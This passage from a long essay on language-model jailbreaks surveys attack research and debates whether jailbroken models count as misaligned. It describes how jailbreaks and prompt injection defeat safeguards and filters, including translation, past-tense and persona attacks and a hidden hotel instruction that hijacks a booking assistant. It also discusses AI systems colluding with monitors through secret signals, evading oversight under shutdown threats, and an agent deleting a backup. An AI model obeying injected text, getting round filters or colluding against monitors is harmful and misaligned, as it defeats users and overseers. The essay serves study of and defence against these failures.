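sentences pushes the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. In the newspaper example β is ln 10, or about 2.3, and with ε = 0.01 the formula gives nine sentences. If the editor made the rude writer a million times rarer, it would give fifteen. Training that makes bad behaviour far less common may therefore make the attacker's prompt only slightly longer.

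Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions, sometimes with extra assumptions. If a developer starts every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well, an attacker can overcome it with a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the instruction's. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies also count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker must write more in total. If the developer generates n replies to each message and shows only the best, the attacker needs (ln n)/β extra sentences. In the newspaper example, that is two extra sentences for 100 replies.

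The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an openly available model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract a model's real bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a substitute. When they gave the original model sentences written by the copy, it began to behave badly after roughly three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times higher for this model than for the version without safety training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from detailed help with a weapon.

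### What the theorem assumes

This theorem guarantees only that a long enough prompt can make the model behave about as badly as its bad component. It is often misread to mean that such a prompt can make any behaviour almost certain, as long as the behaviour has some probability to begin with. Suppose the rude writer is rude in 55 sentences out of 100, each scoring −1, and polite in the other 45, each scoring +1. His average is −0.1, so the prompt can bring the newspaper's average down to about −0.1, which means that about 55 per cent of its next sentences are rude. Wolf and colleagues encourage the misreading when they write of pushing a model's score "very close to -1", which follows only if the bad component itself scores close to −1.

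Some probability of failure isn't enough for the theorem to apply, either. Model B in the earlier example fails 1 per cent of the time on every input, so no prompt can raise its failure rate. Its failures are scattered at random, whereas the proof requires a component that stays bad whatever the prompt. That component must have a fixed weight above zero, and its text must remain distinguishable from the good component's text however long the prompt gets. Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, but experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has two parts that meet these conditions.

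The framework also assumes that every sentence has a correct score, which people would dispute in practice. It looks only at the next sentence, and one bad sentence is much less than a complete set of working instructions. The theorem also allows a prompt as long as the formula requires, so it doesn't apply to a system that accepts only shorter ones. Wolf and colleagues mention length limits as a possible safeguard in theory, but a shorter prompt might still work because the formula gives only a sufficient length.

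### A bad input can exist and still be hard to find

Every password system will admit a thief who enters the right password. If failure means admitting the wrong person, its worst-case failure rate over all possible inputs is therefore 1. People still rely on passwords because a thief has to find the right one. A typical cryptographic key has 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A thief who tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

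A model's security in practice therefore depends on how hard it is to find a bad input, as well as on whether one exists. Someone attacking a chatbot often gets useful feedback, because one wording gets a flat refusal and another gets half an answer. A thief guessing a key gets no such feedback, since a key that is wrong by one digit fails as completely as a random guess. There may also be a great many prompts that work. Wolf and colleagues show that, under a further assumption, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component will succeed. The attacker then needs a decent imitation of that component, and their experiment with Llama 2 suggests that an imitation can be enough.

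Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, accept that a defence can provide real security if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. They distinguish this from a defence that would take a few days to break on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary hardware can break in 24 hours doesn't provide real security, though it may still discourage an attacker with little money or patience.

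A short password can also be safe if the system limits guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, but a cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong tries leaves a thief with a 0.03 per cent chance of guessing it. Without that limit, the thief could soon find the PIN by trying every combination.

### Early experiments

When an attack on a model fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found a way to tell which. They began with two automated attacks that search for a short string of text to make a chatbot produce abusive language. Against Vicuna, an open model trained to avoid such language, the attacks succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

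To check the attacks, the researchers built tests with known solutions. They used GPT-2, a small older model, and tried up to a million strings in front of a passage until they found one that made the model continue with a very unlikely word. Then they ran the automated attacks on the same tests without giving them the solutions. The better attack solved 11 per cent of the tests and the other solved 3 per cent. With ten times as much text to work with, they still solved only 31 and 10 per cent. The attacks missed bad inputs that were known to exist, so their failure against Vicuna was little evidence that Vicuna was safe.

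Attacking models through images was much easier than through text. An algorithm can change a pixel very slightly, measure whether the change helps, and continue in the direction that works. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so this method works poorly on text. Carlini and colleagues attacked open models that accept both images and text, and got the abusive output they wanted in 100 per cent of cases. They counted an attack as successful if a particular word appeared in the reply, which is a lenient test. In one case, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking. They conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed against aligned models.

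A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research had tried to build a very reliable system for a deliberately simple task. It had to read three sentences of a story and add one in which no character was injured. One model wrote the sentences, and a second, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to involve an injury. The researchers set the classifier so strictly that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers noticed almost no loss of quality, because the first model could write a replacement.

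The researchers used adversarial training to improve the classifier. They paid people to write passages involving injury that the classifier would accept, then trained it on those passages. They also generated paraphrases and gave the attackers a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After this training, attackers with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to fool the classifier, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The passages that still got through tended to imply an injury instead of describing it.

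On a test of about 100,000 ordinary passages, 2,447 of which were injurious, the final classifier missed two injurious passages, or about one in 1,200. The original classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed two. The test therefore couldn't detect an improvement that doubled the attackers' work, or show that a paid contractor could still beat the best version in under half an hour. Ziegler and colleagues thought the small classifier's limited ability explained many of the failures. They expected larger models to do much better but still fail sometimes.

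### Attackers who adapt to the defence

By 2025, many developers tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that such tests are nearly worthless, because an attacker who knows how a defence works will not keep using attacks it was built to resist. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and attacked each with a method suited to it. Their automated attacks generate candidate prompts, score the results and revise the promising ones. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

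The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. Most of the 12 defences were originally reported to have rates near zero.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt chosen by computer | 98% |
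| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Puts a separate filter around the model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate filter around the model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to reveal injections | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
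| MELON | Compares two runs of the model to reveal injections | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a standard collection, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent. The figures in the table differ because the same defences faced a different attacker.

The rates in the table aren't comparable, because the researchers generally kept the test that each defence's developers had used. They also don't measure the danger from a casual user. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, gave the search the filter's confidence score for each attempt. On a selection of the tests, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human attackers, counted as a group, succeeded every time. The group was counted as successful if any one participant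 succeeded. That is the right measure if the successful person can publish the prompt, but it doesn't show how often the average participant succeeded.

These results largely support the conjecture from 2023. Nasr and colleagues also concluded from them that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust. Developers can at most try hard to break their own work, report how hard they tried, and make it easy for others to try.

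### Filters that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's filters have held up better than those in the table, at least in Anthropic's own tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original design. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then uses it to generate training examples for the filters. One filter reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway. The system's drawbacks were that it needed 23 per cent more computing and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic.

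Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got around a defense that filtered prompts and replies separately. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, so the prompt filter missed it. Others got the model to disguise its reply, so the reply filter, which didn't have access to the prompt, missed the harmful content. The researchers responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks each reply together with its prompt.

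They then reduced the computation the system needs. The final version uses a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model as it writes. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no work. It averages its scores over neighbouring pieces of text so that one odd word won't stop a reply. When the score rises above a threshold, which happens in about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, a larger filter also examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores.

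To test each version, Anthropic paid people to look for *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

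| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly uses less computation, but whether it is more secure is less certain because the attackers found so few serious attacks. If it were only as strong as the two-stage version, attackers would find an average of about 1.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none nearly half the time. Even if it were only as strong as the earlier design, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. These figures assume the attempts were independent, but each attacker learned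 from earlier failures. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

In about 1,700 hours of work, no one found a strategy that got the final version to answer all eight questions in detail. The paid attackers hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the payment scheme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Other attackers may therefore succeed where one group has failed.

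The one serious attack on the final version took 30 hours to find. That would put off most people who are merely curious, but it would hardly deter a well-funded group planning a chemical attack. Once somebody has found such a prompt, others can reuse it until the company blocks it, so the figure of one success in 198,000 attempts measures how hard the prompt was to find, not how often it works once found.

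An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that disguise requests and replies. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one attack and to 49 per cent with the other, so someone who jailbreaks a model for help with chemistry may get wrong answers. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the model's abilities less.

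Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, whereas Anthropic's attackers rarely got past the company's filters. The filters may partly explain the difference, since most of those Nasr and colleagues tested were small models trained on known attacks. The attackers also had different advantages, including the confidence scores that guided the automated search. The filters' tasks also differ in difficulty. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are unusual in ordinary traffic, and a filter that can interpret them can identify them as dangerous. A prompt injection may only be an instruction to delete a file, which users give assistants every day. A filter can't identify that instruction as an attack from its wording alone, because whether it is one depends on who wrote it.

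### Problems with measuring robustness

Measuring *adversarial robustness*, or how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour under attack, requires knowing what the developer intended. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that many tests get this wrong. Some count a model as broken if it reproduces copyrighted text, even though some developers never trained their models to refuse. Such a model would supply the text to anyone who asked, so counting this as a successful attack confuses a difference in developer intent with a weakness under attack.

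The scoring is another source of error. Testers usually have a language model judge whether each reply is harmful, and Schwinn and colleagues cite research in which such judges were often only slightly better than chance. If the judge is a commercial model, its owner may change it between two studies, so that the same replies get different scores. People also sometimes disagree about what is harmful. Two careful raters could score a reply differently if it agrees to help with a burglary but describes a method that couldn't work.

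Progress is also hard to measure on commercial models. If an attack works in March and fails in April, the company may have made the model more robust, or it may have added a filter that recognises this one attack, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to do more work on open models that stay the same, with shared tests and published code.

They also propose tasks that are easier to score. A developer could train a model to reveal a secret only after a particular hidden input, and researchers could test whether their attacks find it. As with the tests on GPT-2, researchers would know that a solution exists, so failure would show that the attack was weak. They acknowledge that success at finding a secret phrase may have little to do with real attacks. People discovered some effective jailbreaks by rewording ordinary requests, and the automated attacks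 of the time had missed them.

Outsiders once broke large numbers of image defences, but Schwinn and colleagues predicted that they would rarely do the same to language model defences because the work had become too expensive. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language model defences. But they had researchers from three leading AI companies and hundreds of human attackers, so their success doesn't show that a typical university group could do the same.

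### What a proof can cover

Attacks can set a lower limit on a model's worst-case failure rate but not an upper one. An upper limit requires a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. If the most effective known prompt works 20 per cent of the time and a certificate puts the worst-case rate at no more than 35 per cent, the true rate is between 20 and 35 per cent. Researchers can narrow that range by finding better attacks or better proofs.

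Researchers have produced certificates for image classifiers. A typical one proves that if the classifier labels a certain photograph "cat", no change to the pixels below a set size will alter the label. The exact worst case is generally too hard to compute for a network of useful size, so the proofs rely on approximations, and some establish only that the label is very probably stable. Schwinn and colleagues note that most of these methods either couldn't handle large datasets or needed a lot of extra computing. There was also a wide gap between what the certificates could guarantee and what the best attacks could achieve.

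Language models are larger, and it is less clear what the proof should cover. A small change to an image's pixels can be defined precisely, but there is no equally useful definition of a small change to text. Adding the word "not" reverses an instruction, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning unchanged. Someone attacking a chatbot also doesn't have to stay close to an existing text. The proof would also need an exact definition of a forbidden reply. A developer can easily guarantee that a product never prints a particular word by deleting that word from its output. It is much harder to guarantee that the product never conveys the same idea in other words, and some attackers exploit this by getting models to disguise their replies.

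A guarantee for a whole system can sometimes be much stronger than any available for the model inside it. Suppose a hotel's assistant reads guests' emails and can look up free rooms, but the hotel has given it no way to issue refunds. Then no injected instruction can make it issue one, even if the attacker takes over the model completely. This guarantee depends on the ordinary software that connects the model to the hotel's accounts, which engineers know how to check. But it covers only refunds, and the assistant could still tell a guest that the hotel is full when rooms are free.

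Filters and monitoring add protection that is harder to quantify. Suppose a model complies with one hostile prompt in 100 and a filter misses one harmful reply in 100. If these failures were unrelated, one prompt in 10,000 would get past both. But an attacker who can test prompts against the complete system will look for one that defeats both, and that prompt may work nearly every time. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more filters didn't stop their attacks. A second layer helps most when its errors differ from those of the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate filter overlapped less than those of two separate filters, and that the probe and filter together let fewer recorded attacks through than either did alone.

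A system also has weaknesses that its model lacks. Someone might steal a password, exploit a fault in the software that handles files, or find two tools that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Schwinn and colleagues warn that researchers who study models in isolation can miss such attacks. Tests of a complete product, however, reveal little about what its model would do elsewhere. For example, a company can close the accounts of people who keep sending suspicious prompts, but anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run it without the filter and make as many attempts as they like.

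## Whether a jailbroken model counts as misaligned

A model that fails under a rare jailbreak can still be aligned in the developer-intent sense, but not in the worst-case sense. The main disagreement is over intent alignment, which depends on what the model is trying to do. Some people attribute a jailbreak to misuse or a confusing prompt, while others conclude that the model never learned the rule its developer meant to teach.

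### Who is steering the model

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope wrote *AI is easy to control* (2023) partly in reply to people who cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control. They call jailbreaks "themselves an AI control method". A developer trains a model not to insult people, and a user who wants insults prompts it to produce them. Both are steering the model, and it usually follows whoever steered it last. Defenders of this view compare the model to a table tennis ball, which keeps changing direction because two people are hitting it, not because it is hard to control.

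This argument assumes that a model is out of control only if no person is directing it, and that somebody is directing a jailbroken model. If both are true, a jailbreak doesn't show that the model is out of control. But to conclude that the model is aligned, we must also assume that it doesn't matter who is directing it. A critic of the essay rejected that assumption. The critic argued that if a developer wants a model never to make racist remarks, whatever it reads, and it makes them under a little pressure, then the developer has failed to align it, even though the attacker succeeded in directing it.

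Supporters replied that every jailbreak still needs a human to carry it out, so humans keep control. That is true when a person is typing into a chatbot, but an AI agent could jailbreak another AI to get something it needs for a task. A model in training could also find answers that trick the model scoring its work, and no human would have chosen the result in either case.

A developer's success in aligning a model may even help an attacker. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, warns that the better people align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for others to realign it with opposing ones. Wolf and colleagues similarly conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

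*Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, an early LessWrong post, argues that jailbreaking a model (which it calls "prompt injection") is misuse rather than misalignment. It compares models with people and tools. Con artists, politicians and salespeople regularly trick people into acting against their values, but the author would still consider his grandmother aligned if she were tricked this way. The post also points out that we don't expect a kitchen knife to stop working for a customer whose plans its maker would dislike.

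Readers pointed out that nobody excuses a phone lock that opens for a thief, even though the thief is now the phone's user and wants it unlocked. They also noted that attackers can reach a chatbot anonymously and in large numbers, which is much harder to do with a grandmother. Another reader proposed judging a model by how much effort it takes to make it misbehave, just as we consider a man who hits people over mild insults more dangerous than a woman who would become violent only if somebody drugged her. This makes misalignment a matter of degree, which seems right. But the proposal needs a rule for counting effort when attackers reuse a prompt that somebody else found, since publishing the prompt doesn't change what the model is trying to do.

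Another guess in the post is that OpenAI didn't much care whether its model could recite bomb-making instructions, and added refusals mainly to keep embarrassing text out of normal use. If so, a reply that somebody extracts through long trickery doesn't conflict with what OpenAI wanted. One reader objected that this reasoning could excuse any misbehaviour, since outsiders never know a company's true wishes. OpenAI's published *Model Spec* largely answers this objection. It rules out help with a bomb whatever the user writes, so a model that gives such help departs from OpenAI's stated intent, even if it does exactly what its user wants.

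"Misuse" still correctly describes what the user did. The think tank guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, treats misuse and misalignment as separate risks and warns that policymakers are less aware of misalignment. But one event can involve both, just as a bank robbery can involve both a robber and a guard who didn't do his job.

### Confusion about competing aims

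agarriga, who thinks intent alignment is basically happening, accepts that jailbreaks let bad people abuse models. He denies that they reveal bad aims. In his view, developers train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and a jailbreak confuses it about how to trade one against the other without making it evil. Since Christiano's definition of alignment leaves out honest mistakes, a model that misjudges this balance can still be trying to do what its developer wants.

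If this account is right, more capable models should be harder to confuse. agarriga cites experiments by the research organisation FAR AI that tested this prediction. Without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models learned more from each example, but attackers gained more from extra effort than defenders did. The researchers thought large, adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. agarriga calls the result "basically a wash", so it gives his prediction little support.

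There is better evidence that a model can stop refusing without acquiring bad aims in general. *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, by yongzx, compares two effects of further training. Models trained to write insecure code began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Training on harmless material, such as a question about the three primary colours, can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. yongzx doesn't count this as emergent misalignment, and says the key difference is what researchers measure, since the emergent misalignment studies used a broader set of questions.

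Testers could apply the same idea to a jailbreak. After a prompt gets a model to explain how to pick a lock, they could ask it in the same conversation when the last bus leaves, or have it check a contract. If it answers honestly and carefully, the prompt has changed little beyond what the model will help with. If it lies about the bus, "confusion" is a poor description of its behavior. The comparison with yongzx's cases is imperfect because both of those cases involve changes to a model's weights, whereas a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and its effect normally ends with the conversation.

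agarriga's account also fits some attacks better than others. A user who invents an urgent medical reason for a request has made helping look more valuable, so a model could misjudge the balance. But some jailbreaks consist of the same request translated into a less common language. Translation changes neither the benefit nor the harm of answering, so a model that was really weighing them should reach the same decision.

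### A narrow substitute for the intended rule

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, uses attacks of that kind as its main evidence. *Inner misalignment* means that a model has learned an objective other than the one its developer was training it towards, although both produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose a museum trains a dog to bark at anyone who enters at night, and everyone who plays a burglar in training wears boots. The dog may learn to bark at boots, and the museum will find out when the dog doesn't bark at a burglar wearing other shoes.

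The post considers only plainly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No rater marked such a recipe as good during training, so the training signal was correct. The model has read enough to know that people would disapprove of its answering, and apparently it knows this even while jailbroken. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem. Yet users have obtained such answers by translating the request or putting it in the past tense. Anyone who understood the rule "don't help people cause serious harm" would apply it in any language or tense. The post concludes that the model learned something narrower, which produces refusals on inputs like those in its training.

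*When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) supports this conclusion. Its experiments used language games, which change the form of words by a fixed rule. Both open and commercial models trained to refuse harmful requests in one form often failed to refuse them after a minimal change to the rule.

The weak step in the argument is inferring that a model has the wrong objective because it learned too narrow a rule. A customs officer may want to stop drugs but miss them in an unfamiliar package because his idea of what they look like is too narrow. Likewise, a model might be trying to avoid harm but be bad at recognising harmful requests in unusual forms. The post's answer to this objection is that poor recognition doesn't explain models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. The argument therefore depends on whether the model recognises the harm when it complies.

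The post's other conclusion doesn't depend on that. It challenges the *alignment by default* view that human values are so common in training data that a capable model will absorb them fairly easily. Refusing to help with obvious, serious harm should be among the easiest values to absorb. If a change of wording can still defeat it after years of work by skilled researchers, then absorbing values is harder than this view suggests, whatever one calls the failure. One reader preferred to say only that jailbreaks show alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how close to perfect it needs to be.

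Jailbreaks are not central to the case for worrying that AI could cause human extinction. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a reply to Belrose and Pope by a campaigner for a moratorium on AI, says that people with this worry don't make the jailbreak argument. They mostly fear that a future superhuman system will have aims of its own, and a chatbot's vulnerability to odd wording is only indirect evidence about that.

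### Whether the model was deceived

In reply to the February post, one reader mentioned Ender, the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who destroys an alien planet because adults have told him it is a simulation. He does something terrible, but that doesn't mean he has terrible values. Another reader thought the comparison failed because Ender was mistaken about the facts, whereas a jailbroken model usually isn't. If somebody talked a man into murder without threats or rewards, and he fully understood that it was wrong, we would call him unethical.

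One way to separate these cases is to ask whether complying would be reasonable if everything in the prompt were true. In one old jailbreak, a user says that his late grandmother used to sing him to sleep with a recipe for napalm, and asks to hear it again. If the story were true, he would already know the recipe, so repeating it would do little further harm and might comfort him. A reader who made this argument concluded that the model was "a sucker" but had made a sound moral decision given what it believed. The reader also pointed out that the story could work only by appealing to something like a moral system that the model had absorbed.

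Some jailbreaks, such as translated requests and apparently nonsensical strings found by automated search, contain no false story. Deception can't excuse a model for complying with them, because complying would be just as wrong if every word of the prompt were true. Readers disagreed about whether these jailbreaks are more common than ones that use false stories. One believed that most jailbreaks were nonsense strings. Another replied that skilled human attackers tend to use stories people can understand, and that anyone could check by counting the examples in existing jailbreak collections.

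Many attacks belong partly to both kinds. A carefully tuned cover story usually works much less well when paraphrased, even though the paraphrase tells the same lie. The model must therefore be reacting both to the lie and to details of wording that have no bearing on whether it should help.

Even when a prompt contains no lie, the model may not recognise the harm while it complies. A clerk who stamps a stack of forms without reading them doesn't knowingly approve a forged one, even if he would identify it at once when asked about it. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, report that safety training teaches models to recognise unsafe content that an attacker can still get them to produce. This shows that the models can recognise such content, but not that they do so during every jailbreak.

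Researchers can look for more direct evidence by training probes on a model's internal activity. If a probe that reliably detects harmful requests also fires when the model complies with one, the model represents the harm and proceeds anyway. If the probe doesn't fire, the prompt has probably kept the model from representing the harm. A probe can also mislead, because the information it detects may not affect whether the model answers. Probes trained to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed often fail on new types of attack, which suggests that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. If so, whether a jailbroken model represents the harm may also depend on the attack.

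### The character and the network

One reader of the February post thought its question was badly posed. A language model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, and post-training teaches it to speak by default as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In some jailbreaks, the user tells the model to play a different character, such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"). On this view, DAN answers the forbidden request and the assistant remains as well-meaning as before. Alignment describes what an agent wants, and the agents are the characters, so one can ask whether each character is aligned, but the question doesn't apply to the network as a whole.

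This is a coherent way to use the word, and it resembles Wolf and colleagues' treatment of a model as a mixture of good and bad components. But customers deal with whichever character appears, so a developer can't excuse one character's bad behavior by pointing out that the others behave well. The post's author replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. By that standard, for alignment to happen by default, it would have to be easy both to train a good character and to make it so dominant that realistic attacks can't displace it.

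The reader who raised the point agreed that the second is not easy at present, and cited work on stabilising the assistant character by monitoring the model's internal activity and correcting it. Their views had moved closer, but they still disagreed about whether jailbreaks also count against the assistant itself. The post's author thought they do, though only weakly, because some attacks succeed while the model stays in the assistant character.

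### When the attacker is a third party

Prompt injection is a harder case for the claim that a jailbroken model is only being misused. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book the cheapest hotel near a station. One hotel has hidden a line on its page telling AI assistants to choose it, and the assistant books a room there for £400 when a £90 room was available next door. Neither the traveller nor the company that trained the model wanted this.

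Belrose and Pope's claim about control implies little about alignment. They could still say that a human, the hotel's owner, was in control, but by the same reasoning a car is under control while a thief is driving it away. The comparison with a knife also fails, because the person holding a knife decides how to use it.

The February post's argument doesn't easily apply here either. It relies on requests that any model should recognise as harmful, and booking a hotel room is harmless in itself. The instruction is wrong only because of who wrote it, so a model could understand harm perfectly and still obey it.

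Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding is more useful here. If the assistant took the hidden line for part of the traveller's request, it was trying to do what he wanted but misunderstood what that was. If it could tell that the line came from the hotel and obeyed anyway, it was following instructions in general rather than trying to serve the traveller. A clearer boundary between instructions and data would help with the misunderstanding, but not with a model that obeys instructions from any source.

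Testers could try to distinguish them by having the model state where each instruction came from before it acts. A model that correctly attributes the line to the hotel and then books the room wasn't confused about the source. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against defences that mark trusted text, but this doesn't settle the matter, since an injection might work by making the model misread the marks. Prompt injection is clearly a failure to follow developer intent on that input. Whether it is also a failure of intent alignment depends on facts about the model that can't be determined from its output alone.

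### One bad context

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, want to find a model's hidden bad behaviour before it does harm. They describe an agent that behaves well in one context but would behave badly in a related one, for example by inserting a secret weakness into a program. They want a method that starts from the innocent context and finds the one that triggers the bad behaviour. A result would be easy to check by running the model on it and reading the output, but finding one would probably require tools for looking inside the model. None of the approaches they discuss worked at the time.

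Developers sometimes have one AI monitor another, and the monitor might ignore an attack if the other AI included a signal that both understood. Developers could use a successful method to look for that signal. It could also help in debates between AI systems, a proposed way of checking their claims, if the systems had learned to avoid an argument that would change who wins.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks make misalignment difficult to define. One could call a model misaligned if q(x), its probability of an unacceptable response, is high for even one input x. A commenter replied that, with enough searching, one can get any language model to say almost anything. A model turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers, and someone who can choose the numbers at a single position can dictate about 124 pieces of output with a 50 per cent success rate. Attackers who can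 only choose text have less power, but still enough to get unacceptable responses. By this definition every current model is misaligned, so the word no longer distinguishes a model that plots against its users from one that somebody has forced to recite a paragraph.

The alternative is to excuse jailbreaks and call a model misaligned if q(x) is high for some x that isn't a jailbreak. This requires a definition of a jailbreak. Defining jailbreaks as inputs that make a well-meaning model misbehave would be circular, because one would need to know whether the model was well-meaning before classifying the input. A broad definition would let a developer dismiss any embarrassing result as a jailbreak.

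People already disagree about whether particular cases count as jailbreaks. In a dispute that the programmer Simon Willison covered on his blog, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for all its customers. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. The two sides disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak or the model working as intended. We can't tell who was right from the transcript alone, because the answer depends on what security work the developer meant to allow.

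### Three proposed repairs

One suggestion is to search only among plausible inputs, as judged by *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n pieces of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is the nth root of 1/(p₁p₂…pₙ). For example, if every piece has a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. A string of pieces picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would usually have a perplexity in the tens of thousands or more, so a limit of a few hundred would exclude most nonsense strings.

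The limit would still include the grandmother story, which is fluent, and small rewordings of ordinary requests. Angell and colleagues found an innocent paraphrase that made a harmful answer far more likely. Sensitivity to such a paraphrase is a real weakness, but it isn't good evidence that the model intends harm. The limit could also exclude inputs that matter. Two colluding AI systems might well choose an odd string as their signal, since it would never turn up by accident.

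Under another proposal, a model counts as misaligned only if its output stays bad over time. We can colour each possible context red if the model does something bad there, blue if it does something good, and grey otherwise. Each thing the model writes becomes part of its next context. The worrying model starts in a red context and keeps moving to other red ones, never returning to blue or grey, as it would if it were carrying out a plan to seize power. A model that is forced to produce one ugly sentence and then apologises wouldn't count.

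The commenter who proposed this thought it might still include some jailbreaks. Someone who replied agreed, expecting that a strong jailbreak could push a well-meaning model into a long run of bad behaviour. The proposal can also miss serious harm. If an agent deletes a hospital's only backup and behaves well afterwards, the proposal can miss it because the agent has been in a red context only once.

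The same reply suggested asking whether the model is likely to reach such a state "of its own accord", on inputs that nobody chose to make it fail. This test fits many people's judgements about particular cases. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot sometimes became hostile to users who hadn't tried to provoke it, and even people who thought of jailbreaks as misuse considered that closer to misalignment. A model whose assistant character slips during a long, emotional conversation with a vulnerable person would also count as misaligned under this test, but a model jailbroken with the napalm lullaby would not.

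How to treat tests that researchers design is less clear. CSIS describes stress tests in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools, then add competing instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. The researchers don't trick the model into a particular answer, but they deliberately create conditions that could lead it to misbehave. A sensible rule would count that misbehavior as misalignment if a similar situation could arise in real use without anyone arranging it, as could easily happen when a company plans to replace one model with another. The rule gets harder to apply as agents spend more time on the open web, where they routinely read hostile text.

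Collusion is even harder to classify. When one AI sends a signal that makes a monitor ignore an attack, the signal counts as a jailbreak in the sense that it is an input chosen to make the monitor fail, but it is also what Irving and colleagues want to find. A jailbreak might fool a monitor that is trying to catch attacks, while a collusion signal works because the monitor is willing to cooperate. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of why the input worked as well as a record of what the monitor did.

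## How much risk is acceptable under each definition

People who can't agree whether a jailbroken model is misaligned may still have to decide whether to release it. For that they need to know how much harm its failures would do, as well as how often it fails. The simplest way to combine the two is the expected loss:

expected loss = number of responses × failure rate × loss per failure.

Suppose a model gives a billion responses a year and one in a million is unacceptable, so it fails 1,000 times a year. If each failure is a wrong expense total that costs $100 to fix, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, a small sum for a product with that much traffic. With the same failure rate but $10 billion of damage per failure, the expected loss is $10 trillion a year, about a third of what the US economy produces.

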